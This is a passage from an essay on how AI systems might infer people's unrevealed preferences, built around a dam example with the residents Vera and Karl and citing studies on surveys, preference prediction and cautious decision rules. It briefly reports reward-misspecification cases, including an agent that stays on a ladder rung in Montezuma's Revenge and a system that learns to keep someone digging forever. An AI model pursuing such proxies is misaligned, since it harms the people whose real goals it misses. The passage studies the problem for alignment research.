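Arik Levinson (2012) compared Americans' answers to a question about happiness with the local air pollution on the day of the interview. People said they were less happy on days when the air was worse than usual for the place and season. Simon Luechinger (2009) studied Germany, where power plants had to install equipment that removed sulphur dioxide from their smoke. The wind carried the smoke to only some counties, so he could compare places that became cleaner with similar places that didn't. Cleaner air made people more satisfied,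 and the estimated effect was larger than in a simple comparison of clean and dirty places.

None of these people chose the wind or the day's pollution, so their satisfaction can reflect the unidentified term $f(a)$, which their choices don't reflect. At the dam, researchers could compare residents' satisfaction after large and small releases, ideally choosing the size at random. Karl would presumably report more satisfaction after large releases, although he plants exactly as Vera does.

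Learning this about one resident would take a long time. Suppose the release changes someone's satisfaction by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, while everything else in their life makes it vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one answer per spring, a researcher would need about 89 springs of each kind before the difference was twice its standard error. Averaging over hundreds of residents is much faster, but the average would not show the disagreement between Vera and Karl.

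The estimated money value of clean air also depends on $\alpha$, the effect of income on satisfaction. If richer people are more satisfied partly because they are healthier, the estimate of $\alpha$ will be too high and the estimated value of clean air too low. Cheaper rents may also compensate people for living somewhere polluted, so their satisfaction would understate how much they dislike the pollution. Levinson largely avoids this problem by using daily changes in pollution, because rents don't change with the day's air.

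People don't only want to feel satisfied. A resident may want the AI system to prevent a species of fish from dying out in the river, even if they would never learn of the loss and it wouldn't affect their satisfaction. People can also get used to a change that they would have voted against. Life satisfaction is therefore good evidence about how conditions affect people's lives, but it can miss the preferences that surveys on unvisited nature try to measure.

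### Telling an AI or showing it

Perhaps people should just tell an AI system what they want, now that it can read ordinary language. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared this with giving the system examples of a person's choices. In the study, 267 people chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. They later chose from 13 new pairs, and Ellis and Huang checked how often Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choices.

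| What the AI received | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| nothing about the person | 65% |
| the person's written instructions | 71% |
| all 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two well-selected choices were enough to predict as accurately as the average instruction. The last row suggests that words can convey nearly everything the choices did, but that people find it hard to write instructions that do this. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, and the AI's averaged 1,546. People whose choices departed more often from the standard theory of risk were harder to predict from either source, especially from their own instructions.

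People also had trouble telling which source worked better for them. Among those for whom the source made a difference, 56 percent picked the better one, not significantly more than chance. If an AI system lets a resident decide whether to teach it by words or examples, the resident may well choose the worse method.

The new lotteries resembled the old ones, so the earlier choices bore directly on what the AI had to predict, and the result doesn't show that choices are always better evidence than words. Planting choices contain no comparison between releases, so a system would learn more about Karl's favourite release from the single sentence "I like the river full" than from many years of planting choices. The engineer could collect examples by asking residents to choose between imagined releases. But Ellis and Huang paid people according to their lottery choices, so their experiment doesn't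 show that two imagined choices would work as well as two real ones.

When Claude and GPT-5.4 received instructions and choices that pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 percent of the time. Two systems with the same information about a resident could therefore act differently because of how their developers trained them.

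Stated priorities are more abstract than instructions about lotteries. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who had said how much they cared about seven qualities of AI answers, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models, usually comparing several answers to the same question.

Chen and colleagues first measured the qualities from the text, for example by counting phrases that express caution as a sign of safety. People who gave a quality a higher priority did not, on average, favor text that scored well on this measure any more than other people did. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. So people's stated priorities were related to their ratings, but the text measures often failed to capture what people had in mind.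 A resident who asks for a "natural" river could face the same problem if the AI system measures naturalness by how much the water level varies.

Answer length was the feature most strongly linked to the ratings, but it wasn't on the list of priorities. Some participants mentioned it in written comments. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, so their concrete requests provided information that the abstract priorities didn't.

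In a study by Chen and colleagues, personal information barely helped to predict which answer someone would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8 percent of pairs in the right order. Adding the most useful kinds of personal information improved this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model that still treated everyone alike improved it by 1.11. People did differ in stable ways, but about six conversations per person were too few to estimate an individual's tastes well. The ratings are also non-choice data, since participants didn't have to live with the answers they rated highly. The study therefore shows how well one kind of statement predicts another, but not how well either predicts a choice with consequences.

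### From outcomes people can choose to outcomes they can't

Researchers have tested all these measures except life satisfaction against things that people can choose, such as snacks, lotteries and donations, or against other judgements. An AI system would need the measures most for outcomes that people can't choose, so it would have to assume that the relationship between answers and preferences is the same for those outcomes.

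Bernheim and colleagues write this assumption down for two situations, 0 and 1. If $H$ stands for people's answers and $Y$ for their choices, they require

$$E[Y(0)\,|\,H(0)=h]=E[Y(1)\,|\,H(1)=h].$$

The condition means that if people give the same answers about two situations, they must on average also make the same choices in them. The researchers could check this for the snacks by selling them at both prices. The condition can't be stated for a release that nobody will ever choose, unless $Y(1)$ stands for what people would choose if they could.

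Suppose Vera exaggerates by half when she talks about planting. The system can discover this because her behaviour shows how much the right spot is worth to her. She then says that the small release is better for her by 3, so the system divides by 1.5 and concludes that the true difference is 2. But Vera exaggerates threefold when she talks about the river, which her planting choices can't reveal, and the true difference is 1. If small releases also raised her electricity bill by an amount worth 1.5 to her, the system would choose the small release, although the large one would be better for her.

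A correction for exaggeration learned from snack choices may be too small for answers about saving a species. List and Gallet found more exaggeration for public goods than for private ones, and Bernheim and colleagues note that it tends to be worse for options people regard as virtuous. Bernheim and colleagues also expect hypothetical answers to be less useful when a situation is hard to imagine or would change many other decisions at once. Both might well be true of an intervention that only an AI system could carry out.

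Some kinds of answer should carry over from one subject to another better than others. Bernheim and colleagues point out that liking the taste of something has very different implications for food and for paperback novels, whereas expecting friends to approve of a choice means much the same for both. An engineer who wants to move from planting to releases should therefore prefer questions whose meaning doesn't depend on the subject. The engineer would still be assuming that the answers carry over, but the assumption would be more plausible.

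Engineers can indirectly test whether a correction carries over to outcomes people never choose between by using it to predict choices that differ more and more from the ones it was learned from. They could learn a correction from residents' purchases, test it on their choice of holidays, and then test it on local votes about parks and roads. If the correction fails as soon as the subject changes from private purchases to public goods, engineers have little reason to trust it for the river. Bernheim and colleagues used a mild version of this test to select a model. They fitted models to the more attractive snacks and tested them on the less attractive ones, and vice versa, because this was closer than a random split to predicting from one price to another.

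For a stronger test, researchers could question people before giving them control. They could ask residents at twenty dams which water releases they wanted, then pick five dams at random and let the residents there decide. If the corrected answers predicted those decisions, they would probably be a good guide to what residents wanted at the other fifteen. Residents must not know in advance which dams will be picked, and even the chance of being picked could make them answer more carefully than they would in an ordinary survey. The test would cover only releases that residents were allowed to choose, so it could not check their answers about disasters that no one would let them cause.

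It also helps to check whether the answers about a new outcome resemble any already in the system's data. If residents rate every planting between 4 and 7 and the return of an extinct fish at 10, no real choice in the data shows what a 10 means. The system can detect this without knowing the residents' true preferences, just as Bernheim and colleagues could see that stated values at 25 cents didn't cover the range of those at 75 cents. Answers in a familiar range pass this check but may still mean something different for fish than for vegetables.

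Finally, researchers can compare measures that tend to fail for different reasons. Surveys depend on what people are willing to say, and life satisfaction depends on what they have experienced. If both suggest that Karl is better off with a full river, it would take two separate errors to make the conclusion wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence when the measures share a weakness. For example, a dramatic film of a flood could affect a resident's rating and brain activity in the same way, and the agreement between them would then reflect how frightening the film was.

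## Can unrevealed preferences be inferred from revealed ones?

People often predict attitudes that nobody has shown them. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this because he assumes that the cousin values health and he knows that scorpions sting.

The value generalization problem is to predict values that people have had no chance to show. Statistics are sometimes enough. For example, Spotify can predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard, because many other people have listened to it. But no such record exists for an outcome that has never happened. De Font-Reaulx argues that we can still predict people's attitudes to such an outcome, because they value most things for their effects on other things they value.

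### From one value to another

Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu and believes the vaccine lowers her risk. An observer can reason backwards from the injection to her dislike of flu, and then forwards to things she has never been offered, such as an air filter that would keep the virus out of her office. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i),$$

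where $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth to the person for its own sake and the $x_i$ are the things it affects. His simplest version of the impact on $x$ comes to

$$[V(x)-V(\neg x)]\times[P(x|o)-P(x|\neg o)],$$

which is how much $x$ matters to the person, multiplied by how much they believe $o$ changes its probability. Suppose having the flu is 50 units worse for Miriam than not having it, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 percent. The vaccine is then worth $50\times0.06=3$ units to her. If she were already immune and knew it, it would be worth nothing.

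The same reasoning can help us infer some of the missing preferences about the dam. Suppose a large release floods Vera's cellar half the time and a small one never does. Vera would pay at most 60 euros for a pump that cuts the chance of a flood after a large release from 50 to 20 percent, so avoiding a flood is worth $60/0.3=200$ euros to her. Without a pump, the large release costs her $0.5\times200=100$ euros in expected damage. If her garden does equally well after either release and she doesn't care about the river itself, the small release is better for her by 100 euros.

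This is consistent with the result that her choices leave $f(a)$ open. When she decides about the pump, she compares a wet cellar with a dry one under the same large release. To compare the two releases, we had to make two assumptions that her purchases can't confirm: that a dry cellar is worth the same to her after either release, and that nothing else about the release matters.

### Structure in place of data

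Assumptions of this kind can replace an enormous amount of data. An AI system with 20 interventions, each either on or off, can produce $2^{20}$ combinations, so it needs 1,048,575 utility differences to compare them all. If each intervention adds a fixed amount to the person's utility, whatever else the system does, then

$$U=U_0+w_1a_1+w_2a_2+\dots+w_{20}a_{20},$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if intervention $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Now the system needs only the 20 weights. At one answer a minute, a person could supply them in 20 minutes, whereas the full list would take two years without sleep.

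The additive model fails when interventions interact. Suppose a village gets its drinking water from a reservoir and from wells. Residents lose 1 unit if the reservoir is closed for repairs, because well water tastes of iron, and 1 unit if the wells are closed, because reservoir water is more expensive. The additive model predicts a loss of 2 if the system closes both. But the village would then have no drinking water, which might be a loss of 100. Asking residents about one closure at a time would never expose the error, because the additive model fits all their answers perfectly.

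An engineer could add a term for every pair of interventions, raising the number of weights from 20 to 210. Adding a term for every triple as well would raise it to 1,350. Modeling what the interventions cause usually works better. If the model includes where the village gets its water and the fact that people need water, the system can infer, without asking anyone, that closing both sources would be a disaster. De Font-Reaulx's formula also adds up separate effects, so it needs similar care. If the list of effects includes both a wet cellar and the tools that rust in it, the sum may count the tools twice.

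### How well people do it

Children start making such inferences early. In an experiment by Kushnir and colleagues, a squirrel puppet took five toys of one kind out of a box, and three- and four-year-olds then picked the toy they thought the puppet liked. When that kind made up only 18 percent of the toys in the box, the children picked it 1.67 times out of 2 on average. When the box contained only that kind, they picked it 0.96 times, which was not reliably more often than chance. The children seemed to understand that a choice reveals little if there was no alternative.

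Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, explain such results with a model that economists use for consumer choice. In this model, an object's utility is the sum of its features' utilities, people choose noisily, and an observer updates their beliefs about those utilities after each choice. Because a new object can share features with old ones, the model also predicts preferences for things the person has never chosen. Liu and Sun (2018), in *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, found that infants limit this kind of generalisation. At 13 months, they expected an actor's preference to carry over to objects of the same kind in new colours, but didn't expect another actor to share it.

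Adults make similar inferences. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked participants to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for a particular item. The rankings agreed with a model that works backwards from choices to preferences. But people can start from the wrong assumptions. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had participants predict how others would choose between two divisions of payoffs. Participants expected getting less than someone else to bother people more than getting more, but the choosers' decisions showed the opposite.

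Relatives who make medical decisions for an unconscious patient have a problem much like the AI system's, because they must judge what the patient wants in a situation the patient has usually never faced. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that across 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates correctly predicted patients' answers to hypothetical scenarios about 68 percent of the time. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve their accuracy.

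Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent. The rule is a simple case of inferring one value from another, since it assumes that patients value a treatment for the condition it leaves them in.

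People can predict someone's preferences accurately without understanding that individual, if nearly everyone shares those preferences. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* found that surrogates were right 96 percent of the time about whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a hypothetical stroke. But 97.5 percent of the patients wanted it, so always answering yes would have been slightly more accurate. The surrogates did no better than chance at predicting whether patients would join a certain kind of clinical trial, a question on which opinions were divided.

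### Language models as predictors

Language models have learned from much of what people write about their reasons, so they might be able to make these inferences too. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological tasks. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than specialised models did, and could also predict behaviour in unfamiliar tasks. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it. That is a serious limitation in the dam example, where Vera and Karl behave alike for different reasons.

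In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) tested how well simulated people predict real behaviour in new situations. They gave GPT-4o instructions based on a theory of how many steps ahead people reason, and tuned the mix of instructions on data from a few existing games. They then designed 883,320 new games and had 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500 of them. On average, the simulated players assigned people's actual moves 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o did without the instructions, and 1.38 times the probability that a standard equilibrium did. Instructions without a relevant theory, such as those based on personality types, sometimes fitted one game but failed on variations of it.

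These results concern groups, and predicting an individual's attitudes is harder. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in a personality questionnaire as a particular person would. Most predictions stayed close to what is typical of people, which can produce a low average error without capturing anything about the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes an early program for predicting patients' treatment choices as promising. The program was right up to 70.6 percent of the time, about as often as relatives.

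*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) comes closest to testing de Font-Reaulx's idea. In its tests, a user mentions one preference, and a later question concerns a different preference held for the same reason. For example, someone who avoids loud restaurants because noise tires them would probably also like a quiet hotel room. Models followed these implied preferences less well than stated ones. Reminding the models to consider the user's preferences helped, which suggests that they can sometimes make the inference but don't always do so without a reminder.

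The reward models that developers use to train chatbots also perform poorly when preferences vary. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote several answers to each question, then changed the question so that only one answer suited the user. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer 49 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better on all these tests, but even a model that understood people's reasons perfectly would need evidence about which reasons a particular person has.

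### Values that no choice touches

Reasoning from the cellar alone gives the wrong answer for Karl because it sets $r(o)$ to zero, as weak complementarity does. He would pay 60 euros for a pump, the same as Vera, but he values a full river for its own sake at 300 euros, so the large release is better for him by 200 euros.

Value-to-value inference therefore works best when an outcome matters mainly through things that people protect in everyday life. De Font-Reaulx points out that this makes attitudes to many unprecedented catastrophes easy to predict, because a catastrophe would destroy health, homes and much else that people visibly care about. The method is of little use for predicting attitudes to the extinction of a fish that nobody catches or sees, since almost all of the fish's value to a resident may be intrinsic. Related choices can help. If Karl spends his holidays at waterfalls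 and pays extra for rooms with a view of a lake, he probably likes a full river too, although he might enjoy waterfalls only because they are a change from home.

As with the petition, the inference depends on what people believe. If Vera thinks the pump would prevent every flood, avoiding a flood is worth 120 euros to her, not 200.

Even an AI system that has learned a person's beliefs needs a way to handle the false ones. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it hardly affects their health. His formula can use the smoker's own probabilities, which gives the value they now place on smoking, or accurate ones, which gives the value they would place on it if they knew the risks. He leaves open which of these values an AI system should act on.

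### Mistaking means for ends

Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she only wants to stay healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this example to introduce the mistake of confusing what a person wants for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else, which can do great harm even when the mistake is small.

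Suppose Vera's potatoes grow for 98 days, which are worth nothing to her in themselves. She then spends a day digging them up, which she dislikes and values at −1, and the next day she holds a feast worth 100. The cycle averages 0.99 a day. A system that sees her start digging willingly might conclude that a day of digging is worth 5. It would then calculate that the full cycle is worth $(5+100)/100=1.05$ a day, while digging every day is worth 5. If it could, it would have her dig forever, at a true value of −1 a day, which is the worst possible result.

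Potential shaping also gives credit for getting closer to a goal, but takes it back when the person moves on. The system at the potato field instead gives new credit for every day of digging, so it has no incentive to let Vera reach the feast.

Marklund and colleagues prove that in a three-state example of this kind, any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends leads to the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again. They also show how training can cause this confusion. If people compare single steps from the same starting point and consider where each step leads, the usual method learns the total value of each state and treats it as the immediate reward. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) saw something similar in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent they trained had to use a ladder to reach a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

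The theorem covers only the simple example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever people can rarely return to the goal but can repeat an unpleasant step towards it as often as they like. For short clips, Marklund and Van Roy proposed learning a separate estimate of what people expect to happen next. Doing the same here should reduce the confusion, but separating out those expectations perfectly may be too difficult.

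### Is one number enough?

De Font-Reaulx criticises ordinary utility functions because they can show that Miriam values both the vaccine and her health, but not that she values the vaccine because of her health. His own formula still gives every outcome a single number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that for some outcomes no such number exists. For example, someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. If they did, adding ten euros to one option would make them prefer it, but it probably wouldn't.

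Listing every comparison a person is willing to make would avoid assuming that a single number can represent how much they value each option, but the list would be impossibly long and wouldn't help with new choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* instead suggests modelling decisions in stages, in which people first judge the options by each of their values separately, then weigh those values against one another as far as they can, and then decide.

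Suppose a resident scores three options, first for the harvest and then for the life of the river. A small release gets 6 and 2, a large release gets 4 and 7, and no release gets 3 and 1. No release comes last however the resident weighs the two values, because both releases score higher on each. If a point for the river counts $w$ times as much as a point for the harvest, the large release is better than the small one when $4+7w > 6+2w$, that is, when $w > 0.4$. A resident who has never weighed harvests against rivers may have no definite $w$, or may consider anything from 0.2 to 0.6 reasonable.

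Software that fits a single utility function will still return some $w$, and that number will look like a discovery about the resident. If the objection is right, the resident has no such number, so more choices or better predictions can't reveal it. The system could still learn how the resident scores each release on each value and which trade-offs they have already settled. It could also infer some values from others, for example by predicting how a new release schedule would affect the harvest and the river.

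The objection matters more when the AI system controls more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that people are often willing to weigh their values against one another within a limited task, and that a utility function can then represent their preferences. Residents might agree on a weight for spring releases after one evening's discussion. They are much less likely to have settled on weights for everything a system with power over their whole lives could change.

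## How should an AI act on preferences it cannot identify?

An engineer may run out of time, money or willing residents before finding out which release Vera wants, but the AI system still has to set the gates in spring. Any rule it follows makes some assumption about the unidentified term $f(a)$, most commonly the unnoticed assumption that it is zero.

### A zero that decides

Economists who fit choice models usually set the utility of one option to zero and call this a *normalisation*. This is harmless if it only fixes the overall level of utility. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) gives a test for when it is not harmless. As with the predictions that Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied, the data can determine a quantity uniquely only if that quantity has the same value under all the utilities that the model treats as equivalent.

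The chance that Vera plants on the terrace passes this test, because $f(a)$ cancels. Her welfare doesn't. If the noise in her choices comes from passing influences that she feels, the usual measure of what release $a$ is worth to her is

$$W(a)=\sigma\log\sum_h e^{U(h,a)/\sigma}.$$

Adding $f(a)$ to each of her utilities turns this into $W(a)+f(a)$, so the term that disappeared from her behaviour is back at full size.

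Gao shows that changes in welfare, measured in money, do pass the test in the simplest demand models. In those models, the only free constant is the same before and after a price change, so it cancels out of the difference. At the dam, each release has its own free constant. Gao cites a similar case, studied by Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, in which people influence one another. A policy can then change the value of opting out, so an economist can no longer safely set that value to zero.

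Suppose an engineer sets the value of leaving the beds empty to zero after both releases, and a unit of utility is worth 100 euros. The formula then gives each resident a loss of about 103 euros from a large release instead of a small one. This is correct for Vera, who doesn't care about the river when she isn't gardening, but Karl gains about 197 euros. Setting a separate zero for each release assumes weak complementarity for every resident, whereas a single zero for everything would only have been an arbitrary choice of zero point.

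Percentages are even less reliable, because they depend on where the scale puts zero. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is a rise of 1,000 percent in Celsius, 53 percent in Fahrenheit and 3.6 percent in kelvin. Utility has no natural zero, so a report that a release schedule makes residents "20 percent better off" has the same problem.

The engineer can therefore trust the fitted model to predict planting after a familiar release. Before using it to choose a release, they should check whether the ranking changes across several values of $f$. It will change at the dam, so the system should treat the ranking there as unknown.

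### When "could not" looks like "did not want"

Another hidden assumption is which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes they saw both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

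To find out how much such mistakes matter, Freedman and colleagues simulated people who showed a robot the best route they could through a grid with patches of lava. Reaching the goal was worth 2. The robot inferred each person's rewards from the route, using a wrong list of the routes that person could have shown. The table gives the average reward lost by using the wrong list instead of the correct one, over 24 runs of each kind.

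| Could the person show the best route? | Mistake in the robot's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| yes | some routes missing | 0.04 |
| yes | some routes added | −0.04 |
| yes | some missing, others added | −0.001 |
| no, but the robot thought so | some routes added | 0.228 |
| no, but the robot thought so | some missing, others added | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so a few very bad runs produced the high average in the last row. The worst lost 24.7. Losses like this can occur when the route the person showed is the worst one on the robot's list, because the robot then learns the opposite of what the person wants.

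This can easily happen at the dam. Suppose an engineer wrongly thinks that Vera helps to set the release and always plants in the right spot. The engineer then lists her options as the terrace after a large release, worth 5, and the riverside after a small one, worth 6. Every time the operator makes a large release and Vera plants on the terrace, the system treats this as her choosing the worse option and concludes that she likes large releases. If the system started with even odds on whether she prefers the large or the small release by 1 unit, then with $\sigma=1$ ten such springs would move the odds to about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer.

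If a person does something that isn't on the system's list of their options, the system can tell that the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues say it should then fall back on a safe policy. The system can't detect an error this way from Vera's planting on the terrace. Freedman and colleagues also suggest erring towards a long list, because extra options did no harm on average when the best route was actually open to the person.

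Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend that a robot underestimate the options a person had rather than overestimate them. Suppose someone steering a robot arm with a joystick can't help spilling most of a cup of coffee. A robot that thinks the person could have kept the cup upright learns to spill. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that if people always choose their best option, a robot that assumes too many options can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing.

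Freedman and colleagues based their recommendation on an average over randomly generated lists, while Jonnavittula and Losey based theirs on the worst case. For AI-controlled events, the shorter list is safer, because the best outcome is often out of the person's reach and that is when long lists do damage. Watching people for longer is a slow way to discover what they can do, since they rarely demonstrate their bad options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone can either tilt a cup or turn it upside down, and strongly prefers tilting it, 50 demonstrations give at most a 29 percent chance of ever seeing it upside down. Asking residents whether they have any say over the release is much quicker.

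### Guarding against the worst, or against regret

A system that accounts for its uncertainty about $f$ still has to choose. Suppose it estimates that the small release is worth 6 to a resident and the large one $8 \pm L$, where $L > 2$.

One rule is to pick the action whose worst possible value is highest. The large release could be worth as little as $8-L$, which is below 6, so this rule picks the small release. Another rule is to minimise the largest possible *regret*, the amount by which the chosen action's value falls short of the best action's. Regret could be as high as $(8+L)-6=L+2$ for the small release but only $6-(8-L)=L-2$ for the large one, so this rule picks the large release.

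With $L=5$, the large release is worth between 3 and 13:

| | Small release | Large release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst value | 6 | 3 | small |
| largest regret | 7 | 3 | large |

A system that sets the gates every spring can reduce its largest average regret further by mixing its choices. If it makes large releases in seven springs out of ten, its average regret is at most 2.1 per spring, whatever people's true preferences are.

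Both rules' choices depend on where the engineer centres the range. If the engineer had centred it on 5 instead of 8, the large release would be worth between 0 and 10, and the rule that minimises regret would pick the small one. If the centre were 12, the large release would be worth at least 7, and both rules would pick it. We can't learn the right centre from planting records, because moving it only changes $f$.

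The worst-value rule's choice can also depend on which release we treat as uncertain. We could just as well say that the large release is worth exactly 8 and the small one 6, give or take 5. The large release would still be between 3 worse and 7 better than the small one, but the rule would now pick the large one, because the small one might be worth only 1. Regret avoids this because it depends only on differences between the releases.

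Limits that everyone accepts, such as a scale from 0 to 10, can also mislead both rules. With that scale, the planting records imply that the value of the right spot is between 2 and 10 after a small release and between 4 and 10 after a large one. Both rules then pick the large release for both Vera and Karl. They do so only because planting in the wrong spot matters more after a large release, which is not evidence that anyone wants a large release.

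### When it pays to ask

Asking people what they prefer can help more than improving the rule the system follows when it doesn't ask. Suppose the large release is equally likely to be 1 unit worse or 2 units better than the small one. Without asking, the system should make the large release, which is better by $0.5\times2-0.5\times1=0.5$ on average. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it can make the large release only when that is better, which raises the average gain over the small release to $0.5\times2=1$. The answer is therefore worth 0.5, and the system should ask if the burden of asking is less than that.

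Asking is worth less if residents sometimes answer wrongly. Under the noisy choice model with $\sigma=1$, they answer correctly 73 percent of the time when the difference is 1 and 88 percent when it is 2. Following their answers gains about 0.75 on average, so asking is worth only about 0.25. An answer that stays valid for twenty springs is worth twenty times as much, which may justify a proper survey instead of a quick question.

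The value of asking also depends on how sure the system already is. If it thinks the large release is better with probability $p$, and $p$ is at least one third, a truthful answer is worth $1-p$. At 99 percent, that is only 0.01, so the system will rarely ask. The most serious harm of silently setting $f$ to zero is that the system then expects to learn nothing by asking, so it never asks the one question that would correct it.

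*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that uncertainty can also give a system a reason to accept supervision. In the example, announcing the large release and letting the resident veto it gains as much as asking, provided the resident understands the announcement and vetoes the release only when it is worse for them.

### Caution where the designers gave no guidance

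Designers often write a reward function with particular situations in mind, and the system later meets others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the system should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and not as its definition. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward the designer wrote, $r$ the one they really have in mind, and $\xi$ the behaviour that $\tilde r$ produces in the training environment. The method assumes that

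$$P(\tilde r\,|\,r)\propto\exp\{k\,E[r(\xi)\,|\,\tilde r]\},$$

where $k$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. In other words, designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training.

In their example, Alice builds a robot for dirt paths and grass and never thinks of lava. Because training contains no lava, the value she places on it drops out of $E[r(\xi)|\tilde r]$, just as $f(a)$ drops out of planting, so the reward she wrote is no evidence of that value. The system therefore remains uncertain about lava, even if that reward happens to assign it zero.

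Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful, because maximising the average over all the possible rewards is the same as maximising a single average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had it plan for the worst of a sample of possible rewards. In simulated landscapes, it mostly avoided lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted everything it saw into dirt, grass or target. In that case, it had to infer rewards from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to work out what to be uncertain about.

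The main drawback is that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold. At the dam, a system whose designers had considered only releases between 20 and 60 cubic metres a second would not try 80, even if every resident would have loved it.

The method also shares the weakness of the worst-value rule, as its inventors recognized. They compared several reference points, including the robot's starting position and the average of what it had encountered in training. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the close similarity between the test and training landscapes. A system that takes over a whole river may face conditions unlike those in its training.

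They expected that asking the designer more questions would be more useful than caution alone. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) added such questions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combined them with cautious planning. Both methods still depend on someone being able to say what they want when asked.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar states

A more broadly cautious AI would assume that anything far from past experience is probably bad. People have spent centuries arranging their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large random change is much more likely to make things worse than better. If they could easily have reached a better state, they probably would have done so already.

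Searching among many options is a second reason to mark down uncertain estimates. Suppose a system compares 1,000 release schedules that are all equally good, and its estimates of their value err independently, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The schedule that looks best will, on average, look about 3.2 units better than it is, because the system has picked the one it overestimated most. The errors are likely to be largest for schedules unlike any the system has seen, so it should mark those down most.

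Pessimism of this kind would stop the system from running the river dry for slightly better soil. But it wouldn't help the system choose between Vera's favourite release and Karl's, since both residents have seen the river at both levels many times. It is also biased towards the present, which is a problem if the present is bad. A resident whose cellar floods every spring would have to wait for a remedy until the system was confident in one.

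Someone also has to decide what counts as far from experience. A release of 61 cubic metres a second is close to one of 60 by volume, but if the river tops its banks at 61, the result will be unfamiliar to the residents. A system that measured distance in cubic metres would treat the two releases as similar.

### Keeping options open

Hadfield-Menell gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed but incomplete description of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. The losses arise because the things people care about compete for shared resources. If the description includes crops but omits fish, for example, water that the system uses on the crops is no longer available for the fish. In theory, two remedies are to limit the system's impact and to let people revise its goals while it runs, though revision works only if the system hasn't already done something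 they can't undo.

Suppose the AI system could dig a permanent channel that is equally likely to make a resident 2 better off in each of the next ten years or 1 worse off in each. A trial elsewhere will show which after one year. Digging now gains 5 on average, while waiting for the result and digging only if it is good gains 9. If the channel were easy to fill in again, the system could dig now, fill it in if the result is bad, and gain 9.5 on average.

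Waiting is worthwhile only because the trial reveals what the resident wanted. If nobody would ever find out, waiting ten years would gain nothing, while digging would still gain 5 on average. Keeping one option open can also eliminate another. A full reservoir lets the system release any amount of water in summer, but if the fish need high water in spring to spawn, they miss a breeding season while the reservoir is kept full.

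### Doing nothing is also a release

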